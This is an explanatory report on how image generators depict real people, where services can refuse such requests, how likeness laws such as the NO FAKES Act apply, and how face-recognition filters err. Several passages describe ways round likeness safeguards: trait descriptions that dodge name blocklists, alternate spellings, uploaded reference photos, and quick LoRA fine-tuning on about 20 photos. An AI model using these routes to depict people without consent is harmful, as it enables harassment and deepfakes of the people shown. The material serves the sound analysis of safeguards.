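# Can image models reliably refuse to depict real people without consent?

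## How an image model comes to depict a real person, and where it can refuse

An image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt, and in most current products from uploaded photographs as well. Many of these pictures show people, some of them real. A person's likeness is the appearance by which others can recognise them. A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated depiction that is readily identifiable as a particular person, though statutes word the definition differently. Generators can now produce replicas that can be mistaken for photographs, and the person shown may not have consented. Regulators have begun to act. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June 2026 that X and xAI had failed to obtain valid consent for using personal information to generate sexualised deepfakes, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026).

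Companies that run image generators refuse some requests for pictures of real people. How well they can do so depends on how the likeness gets into the picture. The prompt may contain a name that the model learned in training, the user may upload a photograph, someone may have trained the model further on pictures of one person, or the face may resemble somebody by accident. A safeguard that works in one of these cases can fail in the others.

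### From caption to face

A text-to-image model learns from images paired with captions, often billions of pairs scraped from the web. Many of these models are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to each image, and the model learns to remove it, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. Other models are autoregressive. They build the picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the prompt and the pieces before it. The image generator described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) is autoregressive.

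Both types of model generate faces from their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than by looking them up in a collection of photos. The weights encode which visual features go with which words, and the model treats a name like any other words. If thousands of training pictures are captioned "Idris Elba", the clothes and backgrounds vary but the face stays the same, so linking the name to the face reduces the model's error on all of them.

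Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, investigated how many training images of a person a model needs before the faces it generates begin to resemble them. For each of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, they estimated the number of training images, generated 1,000 pictures and compared the generated faces with the real one. The threshold was between 234 and 527 images for three early versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of downloadable models. It is specific to those models and their training data, so it can't be assumed to hold for a 2026 generator.

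The exceptions are at least as useful. The actor Thandiwe Newton appeared in only 172 images under that spelling, yet the model drew her fairly well. Another 12,177 images used the spelling "Thandie Newton", and the model's text encoder represents the two names almost identically. The model drew Cacee Cobb badly despite having 706 images, perhaps because only six showed her alone.

### Four routes to a likeness

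An image model can depict a person from a name it learned in training, but this works mainly for famous people. A model such as Stable Diffusion XL draws Jodie Foster when given her name, but if the name is altered to "Jolie Fuster", it makes up a plausible face from whatever the name suggests about sex and ethnicity. Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues built 1,269 such pairs of names for *NAMESAKES* (2026) and found that more famous people, measured by Wikipedia page views, tend to be depicted more recognisably, though the correlation is moderate and varies by model.

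They also found a way to tell memorised faces from invented ones without a photograph of the person, by generating four pictures from the name and comparing them. The model has probably memorised someone if all four show the same face, and has probably invented the faces if they show four different people. The least famous tenth of the real names they tested gave results much like those for the altered names, even though those people had Wikipedia entries. A private individual, meaning someone who is not widely known and whose name and face there is no reason to include in a filter, will usually be even less likely to be depicted from a name alone.

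That safety disappears once a user uploads a photograph of the person for the model to edit or imitate. This reference image supplies the face directly, so the person need not appear in the training data. Some systems add a branch to the network that extracts identity information from the photograph and feeds it into the generation process. *DiffLoRA* (2024) contrasts this approach with slower methods that retrain the model for each subject. Preserving the face is a selling point, and in December 2025 OpenAI advertised GPT-Image-1.5 as keeping "facial likeness consistent across edits".

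Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small, chosen set of images, takes more effort and produces a more durable result. *DreamBooth* (2022) showed that three to five photographs of a subject were typically enough to teach a model to link the subject to a unique identifier, a string that the user can then put in any prompt to show the subject on a beach or in a courtroom, for example. An extra term in the training objective uses what the model already associates with the subject's general class, which helps the model depict the subject in poses and lighting absent from the photographs.

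The popular method today is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a table of weights W, LoRA learns two thin tables, B and A, and the model uses W + BA instead. If W is 3,000 by 3,000 and the add-on has rank 16, that means training 96,000 numbers instead of nine million. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that this can be done with as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. One of the targets it identified had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Obscurity offers little protection because LoRA can work with 20 images of a person, whereas Verma and colleagues estimated that ordinary training takes hundreds.

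Unintended resemblance differs from the other cases because the user has not asked for a particular person. An early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally drew public figures whom the prompt had not named, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This can happen to private people too. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) compared supposedly artificial faces in several published datasets with the photographs used to train the generators, and found pairs that look like the same person. A generated face can also resemble someone who was not in the training data, by coincidence.

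### Five places to stop a request

Suppose a user of an online service uploads a snapshot of a neighbour, types the neighbour's name and asks for a photograph of him in handcuffs. The company can intervene at five points: the user's account, the prompt, the uploaded photo, the model's weights and the finished picture.

At the account level, a service can check who the user is and what they are allowed to do. Google Cloud uses an allowlist of approved projects to control photorealistic depictions of prominent people in its video model, Veo. OpenAI's video app Sora, since discontinued, required users who uploaded pictures of people to attest that those people had consented, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. But someone tormenting a neighbour would falsely attest to consent. A consent registry, which records who has allowed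 or forbidden the use of their likeness, could work better by tying each permission to the account that holds it. Account controls can't prevent accidental resemblance, because a user who isn't trying to depict a real person has no reason to seek permission.

The next place to refuse is the prompt, where a name blocklist refuses prompts that contain listed names. DALL·E 3 had one, and ChatGPT also rewrote prompts to remove public figures' names. But the neighbour's name isn't on such a list, and a blocklist doesn't catch famous people whom the user describes without naming. One test prompt in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) is meant to produce Daniel Craig's likeness without naming him, from a list of traits that starts "British, tall, lean, angular face". A blocklist can also miss alternative spellings, an uploaded photograph with the words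 "this man", and the made-up identifier that a fine-tuned model uses for a person.

Newer services add a language model that reads the whole request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes such a check before generation starts. The service might well refuse to show a neighbour in handcuffs, but it would be refusing because of the scene, so a request for the same neighbour at a barbecue would go through.

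An identity classifier can check an uploaded photograph by comparing the face in it with those on a protected list of people the operator wants to block. The program first computes a face embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that pictures of the same person lie close together. It then measures how similar this embedding is to each one on the protected list and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. If the photograph shows a neighbour who isn't on the list, the program can still compute an embedding but has no entry to match it to. Checking uploads also can't prevent a likeness that is produced without one, either from a name the model has learned or by accident.

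Developers can also change the weights so that the model cannot draw the person. One way is to clean the training data. Alper and colleagues mention speculation among users that the makers of Flux, another downloadable model family, removed personal names from captions, which might explain why it draws celebrities poorly. Another way is unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a given person's likeness. Both methods target faces that the model learned in training, which probably don't include the neighbour's. Users can still supply a face in a reference image or add it later by fine-tuning, which is why Hawkins and colleagues think developers of downloadable models will struggle to prevent deepfakes completely.

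The last thing a service can check is the finished picture. An identity classifier at this stage can in principle cover all four routes, because it examines the face regardless of how the model came to produce it. OpenAI added such a filter to DALL·E 3 to remove images of public figures after generation. Google Cloud has separate error codes for a celebrity detected in the prompt and one detected in the output image. The neighbour gets past this check too, because he is not on the list. The service could compare the output with the upload and establish that both show the same man, but that would not show who he is or whether he consents.

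All of this assumes that the company runs the model. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without any of the filters. Changes to the weights themselves remain until the user fine-tunes the model. A website that hosts fine-tuned add-ons can delete them, but it can't control what people do with files they have already downloaded, as *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes of CivitAI, one of the main hosts.

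### What "reliably" means

Measuring reliability takes two error rates: the share of forbidden depictions of protected people that the system lets through, and the share of permitted images that it blocks, known as over-refusal. The first rate isn't enough by itself, because a filter that blocked every image would never let a protected face through. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes an option close to this, which disables the generation of people or faces altogether. That option is very effective at preventing forbidden depictions, but it is useless to anyone who wants a portrait.

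An identity classifier can make two kinds of error. A false non-match, in which it labels two pictures of one person as different people, lets a protected face through. A false match, in which it labels pictures of two different people as the same person, blocks an image that should have been allowed. Raising the threshold for a match produces more false non-matches and fewer false matches.

The trade-off also exists for whole systems. When OpenAI added refusals by the chat model to the other filters on its GPT-4o image generator, the system produced less output that broke OpenAI's policies but refused more acceptable requests, on all three of OpenAI's test sets. Those tests covered every kind of forbidden content, so they don't give a separate error rate for likenesses.

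When forbidden requests are rare, a filter with low error rates can still be wrong in most of its refusals. In an invented example, a service receives a million requests for pictures of people, and 1,000 of them would depict a protected person without permission. A filter that misses 5% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest lets 50 forbidden pictures out and stops 9,990 legitimate ones, so more than nine in ten of its refusals are mistakes. *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, by the user mkcoder on Google's developer forum, describes what seems to be one such mistake. The system blocked a prompt for a close-up of "John Smith", with short brown hair and a sharp suit, and returned a code that Google's documentation now lists under "Celebrity".

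The first error rate also depends on who counts as protected. A company that measures it only over the names on its own list can get an excellent result. If the law also protects the neighbour, the rate has to include every unauthorised picture of him, and a filter that works from a list of famous faces will miss practically all of those pictures.

### Knowing who, and knowing whether they agreed

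Even perfect face recognition would not show whether a person had consented to being depicted. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a developer posting as Xerost described building a service on a Google video model to make clips of a celebrity artist. The developer said that the artist and the artist's agency had signed a licence covering AI-generated video. The system rejected the artist's photograph before generation began, with a message that it contained "certain prominent individuals". If the account is accurate, the filter, which had no way to look up the licence, identified the artist correctly but blocked a use the artist had agreed to.

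An image service can also identify a private individual without knowing whether that person has consented. In July 2026 Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, with a feature that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. The tag identified the account's owner, so the service needed no face recognition, but it had no sign that the owner had agreed. Meta treated people as available unless they had opted out, and did not notify them when somebody used their likeness, as Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported. Meta withdrew the feature within days, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*.

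A consent registry could in principle have helped in both cases, but only if the service knew which person to look up. Each entry would also have to record which uses the person allows, and by whom. The artist's licence covered AI-generated video, but that does not establish whether a stranger may put the artist in an advertisement.

For everyone without an entry, the company has to choose a default. OpenAI changed its default in March 2025. Its DALL·E models had tried to block images of all public figures, whereas the GPT-4o generator would draw adult public figures, within its other content rules, unless they opted out. BGR quoted OpenAI's Joanne Jang as saying that the opt-out list was for "anyone who can be depicted by our models". Because the model accepts uploaded photographs, it can depict nearly anyone, including people who have never heard of the list.

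## What likeness law requires of a generator

A company might hope that the law sets the default for people who have never heard of its opt-out list. The United States has no general federal law on likeness. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), the most detailed attempt at one, is a bill that would give every person a right over realistic computer-generated copies of their face and voice. An engineer could try to use the bill as a specification for a filter that refuses a request whenever the resulting picture would be unlawful.

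A general-purpose image generator could comply with the bill without having a likeness filter. Also, no filter could block exactly the pictures whose publication the bill would make unlawful, because whether publication is lawful depends mostly on facts outside the picture.

Senator Chris Coons introduced the NO FAKES Act (S. 4591) on 20 May 2026 with Marsha Blackburn and fourteen other senators. In *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the law firm Manatt judged the May version closer to enactment than the bill had been in any earlier session. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it on 18 June. On 24 June Senator Chuck Grassley reported it to the full Senate with a replacement text, and it was placed on the Senate's calendar, which lists bills eligible for a floor vote. Everything below refers to that replacement text. The bill binds nobody unless it is enacted, and it would then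 take effect after 180 days and cover only later conduct.

Under the bill, someone who posts a picture is liable only if all of these are true:

1. The picture is a digital replica of a real individual.
2. The poster has displayed it, distributed it or otherwise made it available to the public.
3. Neither the individual nor anyone else who holds the right has authorised that use.
4. No exception applies, such as those for news and satire.
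5. The poster knows that the use is unauthorised, or has wilfully avoided finding out.

A program can make a decent guess from a finished picture about whether it shows a real person, but the picture gives it no evidence on the other questions likeness law raises, such as whether that person consented.

### Recognisable to whom?

The bill defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as someone's voice or visual likeness, which excludes cartoons and rough sketches. An edited photograph counts if the edit has materially altered the "fundamental character" of the person's appearance in it. Brightening a wedding picture presumably would not count and putting a neighbour in handcuffs presumably would, but a court would have to decide the many cases in between.

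The bill does not specify who must be able to identify the person depicted. Strangers recognise a film star, but usually only family, colleagues and neighbours recognise a private individual, and those are the people whose opinion of him a fake arrest photo would damage. If their recognition is enough, a picture can be a replica even when almost everyone who sees it doesn't know who he is. The bill provides no particular threshold for an identity classifier. People also recognise each other by more than faces, such as by a tattoo or a uniform.

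The right does not depend on fame. The bill defines an "individual" as "a human being, living or dead", so a protected list that matched it would need an entry for everybody. Covering the dead is even harder, because their heirs would hold the right for ten years after the death and could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years, by showing continued authorised public use of the voice or likeness. Whether somebody may publish a new picture of an actor who died 12 years ago could depend on whether the heirs had filed a renewal with the Copyright Office.

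Fame does matter when a resemblance is accidental. The replacement text contains a new limit on liability for "purely coincidental" resemblance. Suppose a dental clinic publishes a generated stock photo and the smiling patient happens to look like a schoolteacher two states away. The clinic would not be liable, because the teacher has not achieved public recognition. It would lose that protection if the accidental double were somebody who had achieved public recognition and whose likeness had commercial value. Printing a disclaimer about coincidental resemblance would not count as evidence either way. (Courts have already had to rule on lookalikes, including human ones.)

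This is the part of the bill that best fits the filters companies run. Comparing each output with a list of famous faces would catch the accidental resemblances that can still lead to liability. It would miss accidental resemblances to private individuals, but those mostly don't lead to liability. The fit is limited to accidental resemblances, however. If a user deliberately uploads a schoolteacher's photograph, the teacher has the same right as a film star.

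### Making the picture and supplying the tool

The bill imposes liability for making a replica public. A user who generates a picture of a neighbour and keeps it on a laptop does not violate it. The committee's rewording supports this reading. The May text gave individuals the right to authorise the use of their likeness "in a digital replica", and several exceptions covered replicas "produced or used" for certain purposes. The June text gives them the right to authorise "the use of a digital replica", and those exceptions now refer only to use.

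Companies that supply tools face a separate, much narrower rule. A product or service is unlawful if it is "primarily designed" to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", if it has only limited commercially significant use apart from that, or if its maker knowingly markets it for that purpose.

The fine-tuned add-ons that Hawkins and colleagues studied look like the clearest case for liability. A LoRA file trained on 20 photographs of one woman has almost no use except to depict her. Anyone who distributes the file knowing she has not consented would probably be liable, even if nobody ever published a picture made with it. A website that existed mainly to distribute such files would also fall outside the bill's definition of an online service, so it could not use the notice-and-removal procedure that protects ordinary platforms.

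An app that undresses whoever appears in an uploaded photo is a harder case. Its purpose is clear, but its makers had no specifically identified individual in mind. A court might decide that the customer identifies the individual by uploading the photo. On a stricter reading, this clause does not cover the app, but it still covers customers who publish its output.

The bill contains a safe harbour for anyone who offers a product capable of making replicas, which includes general-purpose generators. Unless the product meets one of the grounds above, its supplier is not liable, "directly or secondarily", for replicas that other people publish. So if a user makes the handcuffs picture with a mainstream image model and posts it to a neighbourhood group, the user may owe the neighbour money, but the model's developer would not. The developer does not need a blocklist, a classifier or an opt-out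 form to qualify for the safe harbour.

However, a developer would risk bringing its whole product under the tool clause if it advertised a general model as the way to make pictures of a named singer, knowing that she had not agreed.

### Permission has to be specific, and it expires

The bill sets conditions on consent. A licence from a living adult is valid only if it is in writing, signed by the individual, limited to ten years, and contains a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. For someone under 18, the limit is five years, a court has to approve the licence, and it ends when the person turns 18. Collective bargaining agreements that address digital replicas can set different terms. The bill leaves unclear whether a friend's spoken permission counts as authorisation without being a licence.

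A checkbox on which the uploader swears that everyone in the photo has consented records none of this. Even a proper licence would be hard for a filter to apply, because the same face can be licensed in one image and not in another. If a singer signs a ten-year licence in 2027 for AI-generated concert posters, a poster made in 2036 could still be used in 2040, because the bill lets authorised replicas stay in use on the licence's terms after it expires. The licence would not cover a nearly identical poster made in 2038, or a vodka advert showing the singer made at any time.

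Xerost reports that a licensed artist's photograph was blocked. This may be the opposite error, because the bill would allow that use if the licence was as described.

### One file, several legal answers

The exceptions depend on what the publisher does with the replica. They cover:

- news, public affairs and sports reports in which the replica is the subject or is materially relevant to it;
- documentary, historical and biographical works, including somewhat fictionalised ones, unless the replica creates a false impression that the work is authentic and the person took part;
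- commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody;
- uses that are "fleeting or negligible";
- advertisements for any of these works, if the replica is relevant to the work advertised.

Suppose four users give a generator the same prompt, asking for a photorealistic picture of a senator in handcuffs, and each gets the same image. A satirical magazine puts it on the cover, a newspaper prints it beside an article about political fakes, a fraudster emails it with a request for donations to the senator's defence fund, and a bored student laughs at it and deletes it. Under the bill, the magazine and the newspaper probably have an exception, the student has published nothing, and the fraudster could be liable.

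If a service asked users what the picture is for, some would lie, and others would tell the truth and later change their minds. A stranger could also copy an honest satirist's picture and repost it without the joke.

A defendant could not escape liability by telling the public that a replica was AI-generated or unauthorised. A label might still help a documentary maker, because the exception for documentaries depends on whether viewers get a false impression. The watermark that a generator adds to its output may therefore help only some publishers.

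Sexually explicit pictures are simpler because none of the exceptions applies to them. A generator that refused every sexual picture of a recognisable person would block some that the person had agreed to and some that nobody would publish, but it would not block journalism or satire that the bill protects. For these pictures, a filter that checks the scene without identifying the person comes fairly close to matching the law.

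### What services would have to do

Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) summarises the bill as a requirement to remove unlicensed deepfakes from online platforms, and most of the bill's detailed provisions do concern removal. A person who finds a replica on a platform sends a signed notice that identifies the person depicted and the location of the material, and states in good faith that the use is unauthorised and that no exception applies. The platform keeps its safe harbour if it takes the material down as soon as is "technologically and practically feasible".

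A site that mainly shows material uploaded by its users must then also remove later uploads that match the picture's digital fingerprint, which identifies copies of a particular file. Under the bill's definition, a fingerprint must be almost certain not to match different material. This protects unrelated pictures from removal, but it also makes the fingerprint useless against new replicas of the same person. If someone generates 40 versions of the neighbour in handcuffs and the neighbour reports one, the fingerprint stops only copies of that one, and he has to find and report the other 39 himself.

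Beyond this, the bill imposes no duty to monitor a service for replicas. A company's voluntary use of a tool for removing content would not by itself prove that it knew about a particular violation. Without that clause, a cautious lawyer might have advised against running a face classifier, because its ability to recognise people could be used to show that the company knew about violations. The clause mentions tools that "remove or disable access to content", so it is less certain whether it also covers a tool that refuses to generate content.

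The minimum damages would likewise be no lower for a company that had refused to generate likenesses. An individual who published an unauthorised replica would owe at least $5,000 per work, and a company that is not an online service at least $25,000. An online service would also owe $25,000 per work if it had made a good-faith effort to meet its notice-and-removal duties. Otherwise it would owe $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work, which it would reach after 150 copies. Injured people could instead claim their actual losses plus the defendant's profits if that came to more, and could also claim punitive damages for wilful violations.

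The private individual could ask a court clerk for a subpoena that makes the platform disclose who posted the picture, and he would recover reasonable attorney's fees if he sued and won. But these remedies would help him only after the picture is published and he learns that it exists.

### The law already in force

State law already gives Americans some protection, mostly by letting them control commercial use of their identity (the right of publicity). New York's Civil Rights Law forbids using a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. California's Civil Code covers knowing use on products or in advertising, and sets minimum damages of $750. Neither statute requires the person to be famous, but both require some commercial use. A man who posts a fake arrest photo of his neighbour out of spite, and sells nothing, probably violates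 neither. The neighbour would have to turn to other law, such as defamation.

Newer state statutes address AI more directly. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 covers making a person's voice or likeness available to the public while knowing that the person has not authorised it. It also covers tools whose primary purpose or function is to produce an individual's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation, much like the tool clause in the federal bill. A 2024 California law on dead celebrities applies to anyone who "produces, distributes, or makes available" a digital replica of a deceased personality in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording without consent, so making the replica can be enough to break the law. But the law protects only people whose identity had commercial value when they died, and a still picture is not an audiovisual work.

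The NO FAKES Act would leave much of this state law in place. It would override state claims about digital replicas in expressive works, except for claims that existed on 2 January 2025 and state statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. States would have less freedom to adopt new, stricter rules for other replicas.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and requires social media and similar sites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. It protects private individuals as fully as celebrities, but it does not cover a fake image of a neighbour in handcuffs, because that image is not intimate.

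European approaches differ from one another as much as they differ from American ones. In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending the country's copyright act to require consent before anyone could make a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice available to the public. Protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. Like NO FAKES, the proposal targeted publication. It covered everyone and allowed satire and parody.

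Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires transparency, not consent. Providers of generators must mark synthetic output in a machine-readable way, and people who use an AI system to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. A correctly labelled deepfake of an unwilling person therefore satisfies Article 50. The disclosure duty also exempts people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, which includes most people who would use a deepfake to harass a neighbour. The Act's outright bans are in Article 5, so a system can meet the labelling rules and still be unlawful for another reason.

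| Law | People covered | Forbidden act | Who is liable | Must consent come before generation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act (bill, June 2026 text) | Everyone, and the dead for 10 to 70 years | Making an unauthorised replica public; supplying a tool designed or marketed to replicate specific people | Publishers; platforms after notice; makers of such tools | No, except in effect for single-person tools |
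| New York and California right of publicity | Any living person | Commercial use of the likeness | The advertiser or seller | No, before the commercial use |
| Tennessee ELVIS Act (2024) | Any individual | Commercial or knowing public use; supplying a tool made mainly for unauthorised likenesses | Users, publishers and makers of such tools | No, except in effect for such tools |
| California law on deceased personalities (2024) | Dead people whose identity had commercial value | Producing or distributing a replica in audiovisual works or sound recordings | Producers and distributors | Yes, on its wording |
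| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Any identifiable person | Publishing non-consensual intimate images | Publishers; platforms that do not remove them | No, before publication |
| Denmark's proposal (2025) | Everyone, until 50 years after death | Making realistic imitations public | Publishers | No, before publication |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (2024 text) | Nobody in particular; the public has to be told | Leaving synthetic content unmarked or deepfakes undisclosed | Providers and professional users | No |

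Most of these rules allow a general-purpose generator to produce the image and leave its operator to deal with any consequences afterwards. One exception not in the table is federal law on child sexual abuse material, which covers images altered to show an identifiable minor in sexual conduct. It punishes possession as well as distribution, so an offence can occur before anyone publishes the image. Privacy law can also apply to generation, as it did in Canada's finding against X and xAI, and it does not depend on a right of likeness.

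When a company refuses to draw a living, clothed adult, it is usually applying its own policy rather than following a legal requirement. It may have good reasons, such as decency or avoiding bad publicity or a lawsuit under some other law. But its policy can be stricter than likeness law in some cases and laxer in others, so counting refusals does not measure compliance.

### The free-speech dispute

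The sharpest criticism of NO FAKES is that it would remove too much. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, signed a letter urging the committee not to advance the bill. Writing for the EFF, Mullin (2026) argues in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that it would make lawful speech easier to suppress. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, calls it another layer of internet censorship and objects that it fails to target the real privacy harms of AI replicas. At the hearing on 18 June, three Republicans on the committee raised free-speech concerns (Complete Music Update, 2026). One of them, Ted Cruz, who had led the TAKE IT DOWN Act, questioned whether the bill protects AI parody well enough.

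The sponsors answer that the bill already excludes replicas covered by recognised First Amendment protections, and that a platform is liable only if it knows a replica is unauthorised. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, from Senator Blackburn's office, also points to a new counter-notice procedure that lets the person who posted a picture contest its removal. Anyone who sends a removal notice without considering in good faith whether an exception applies would owe at least $25,000.

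The exceptions are broad on paper, but their weakness is that platforms apply them before any court does. A platform that receives a complaint about a satirical picture can remove it at no legal risk, or keep it up and risk liability if a court disagrees that it is satire. The bill limits the platform's liability to actual damages only if the platform reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica. A reasonable belief that the material was a replica but also a parody does not reduce the damages.

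The counter-notice is also burdensome. The satirist must sign it in person before a notary, swear to it under penalty of perjury, and supply an address, telephone number and email address, which go to the person who complained. The platform may then restore the picture after at least 14 days, but it does not have to. Few people will go to a notary to restore a meme, so the EFF's worry seems well founded on this point. The committee's replacement text kept the notary requirement.

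The EFF also worries about the performers the bill is meant to help. They can license their likenesses to a film studio or record label, and Complete Music Update reports that the EFF considers the limits on such licences too weak. If so, a filter could correctly confirm a valid licence and still approve a picture that the person in it dislikes.

Refusing to generate an image raises the same conflict, with even fewer procedural protections for the user. Someone whose prompt about a senator is blocked isn't told who objected and can't file a counter-notice. A generator that refuses to depict any politician will block images meant for a magazine cover as well as those meant for a fraudster's email.

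### Who gets sued

A lawsuit from November 2026 shows whom a likeness claim targets under current law. Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026) reports that the basketball player sued PlayVision, the company behind a sports-betting research app called Bron, and its co-founders, Anish Gupta and Marc Zoghby. He filed in federal court in Manhattan on 17 November. CBS News' *LeBron James sues makers of AI sports-betting app* reports that his claims rest on publicity rights and trademarks.

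The complaint describes an advert in which an AI-generated figure resembling James sits in a locker room and scrolls through the app. Reposts helped it reach about a million views before it came down. James accuses the defendants of faking his endorsement to sell subscriptions, and wants damages, the money they earned and an order barring them from using his name. No court has ruled on these allegations.

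Inquisitr lists the advertiser, PlayVision, and its two founders as defendants, but not the company whose model produced the figure. This fits current law, because the right of publicity applies to whoever uses a likeness to sell something. Under NO FAKES, the safe harbour would have protected the model's maker unless the tool was built or marketed to replicate specific people. PlayVision would have faced a minimum of $25,000 for the advert, not multiplied by its million views, or James's actual losses plus PlayVision's profits if those were higher.

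James should be an easy case for a filter, since any list of famous faces ought to include his. But according to the complaint, the figure also had his tattoos, his voice and a No. 23 jersey with "Bron" on it. If the advert had shown the same man from behind, a face classifier would have had no face to compare, but basketball fans would still have known who he was supposed to be.

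## Face-recognition benchmarks: how well a filter can spot a protected face, and for whom

An identity classifier can only check a face that is visible. When the face is clear, the best programs rarely make mistakes in US government tests, but those tests use photographs of real people, not generated pictures. A filter also compares each picture with every face on its protected list, so a tiny error rate per comparison can add up to a large one per picture. Error rates differ by sex, age and region of birth.

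### From a face to a score

The program first finds each face in the picture, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network converts the aligned face into a list of numbers, usually several hundred long, called a face embedding. Developers train the network on many photographs of each of many people, adjusting its weights until photographs of the same person produce similar embeddings and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. No single number in an embedding corresponds to a simple feature such as the width of a nose.

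The program then compares the new embedding with the stored embedding of each person on the protected list. A common measure is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b of n numbers each, it is

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

This score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, pictured as arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

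In the last step, the filter compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and an uploaded photograph scores 0.62 against a listed singer, the filter blocks the request. Grother (2026) explains in *Face Recognition* that the system's owner chooses the threshold to implement a policy. Patrick Grother works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs the main public benchmark of face recognition.

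NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, warns against reading scores as probabilities. A score of 0.62 does not mean a 62% chance that the two faces belong to one person. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1 and others use 300 to 10,000, so a threshold that suits one program is meaningless in another. Even within the same program, the threshold often needs resetting after an update.

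Scenario, a platform that resells access to other companies' image and video models, runs this kind of check before it passes a request to ByteDance's video models Seedance 2.0 and 2.5. It looks for the faces of well-known people in the user's reference images and video frames. According to Scenario's *Content Policy & Copyright*, a match stops the job with the message "Detected likeness to public figure(s)", and the user isn't charged for the generation. The policy doesn't include the list of people or the match threshold, so an outsider can't work out either error rate. Scenario advises blocked users to upload an AI-generated portrait instead of a real photograph.

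### What a longer list costs

Let f be the false match rate for a single comparison. Suppose a protected list has N faces, and a picture shows somebody who isn't on it. The filter leaves that picture alone only if all N comparisons come out as non-matches. Each does so with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, all of them do so with probability (1 − f)^N, which gives

chance of wrongly blocking an innocent face = 1 − (1 − f)^N

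When N × f is well below 1, the chance of wrongly blocking a face is close to N × f, so a filter with a list ten times as long blocks about ten times as many faces of people who aren't on it.

One in a million is a reasonable starting value for f. Apple claims roughly that rate for Face ID, the face check that unlocks an iPhone.

| Faces on the list | Innocent faces blocked, if f is one in a million |
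|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

NIST illustrates the first row with a casino that keeps a list of 500 known cheats. If 10,000 people visit in a day, about five of them set off a false alarm. Casino staff can then take another photograph or look at the visitor's car and companions, but an image service that refuses automatically makes no second check.

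A hypothetical service generates a million pictures with one face in each. One per cent of them, or 10,000 pictures, show somebody on its 10,000-person list. Its filter misses 5% of these, so it stops 9,500 and lets 500 through. It also wrongly stops about 9,850 of the other 990,000, so roughly half of all its blocks are mistakes.

A filter is more likely to block a picture of several people by mistake. If a generated wedding picture shows ten guests who aren't on the protected list, the filter makes 100,000 comparisons and has a 9.5% chance of blocking the picture.

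The 5% miss rate is for a single picture, so it also understates the chance that a user who keeps trying will get one past the filter. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a user who made ten attempts would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the increase is smaller, because a filter that catches one picture of a face will tend to catch the next, and the service can suspend an account that keeps triggering it.

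The formula assumes that the N comparisons are independent, but they all use the same embedding of the same face, and a stranger who falsely matches a listed actor is more likely than other strangers to match the actor's brother. For a given average f, this clustering can only bring the share of blocked faces below N × f. But it also concentrates the mistakes on the same people. A man who looks like a senator may be blocked every time he tries to make a picture of himself, rather than facing a separate 1% risk with each upload.

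Some programs don't follow the formula. NIST describes programs that adjust each score according to how the face compares with the rest of the list, and others that store the list as a searchable graph and skip most of the comparisons. With some of these programs, the false alarm rate stays roughly flat as the list grows, which would help a filter with a very long list. But a score may then depend on everyone else on the list, and deleting one person may be complicated, which matters if people can withdraw.

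### How accurate the best programs are

NIST's benchmark, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, runs developers' finished software on photographs the developers have never seen. One-to-one tests check whether two photographs show the same person. One-to-many tests check whether the person in a photograph appears in a large database, just as a filter checks whether a person is on its list of protected people.

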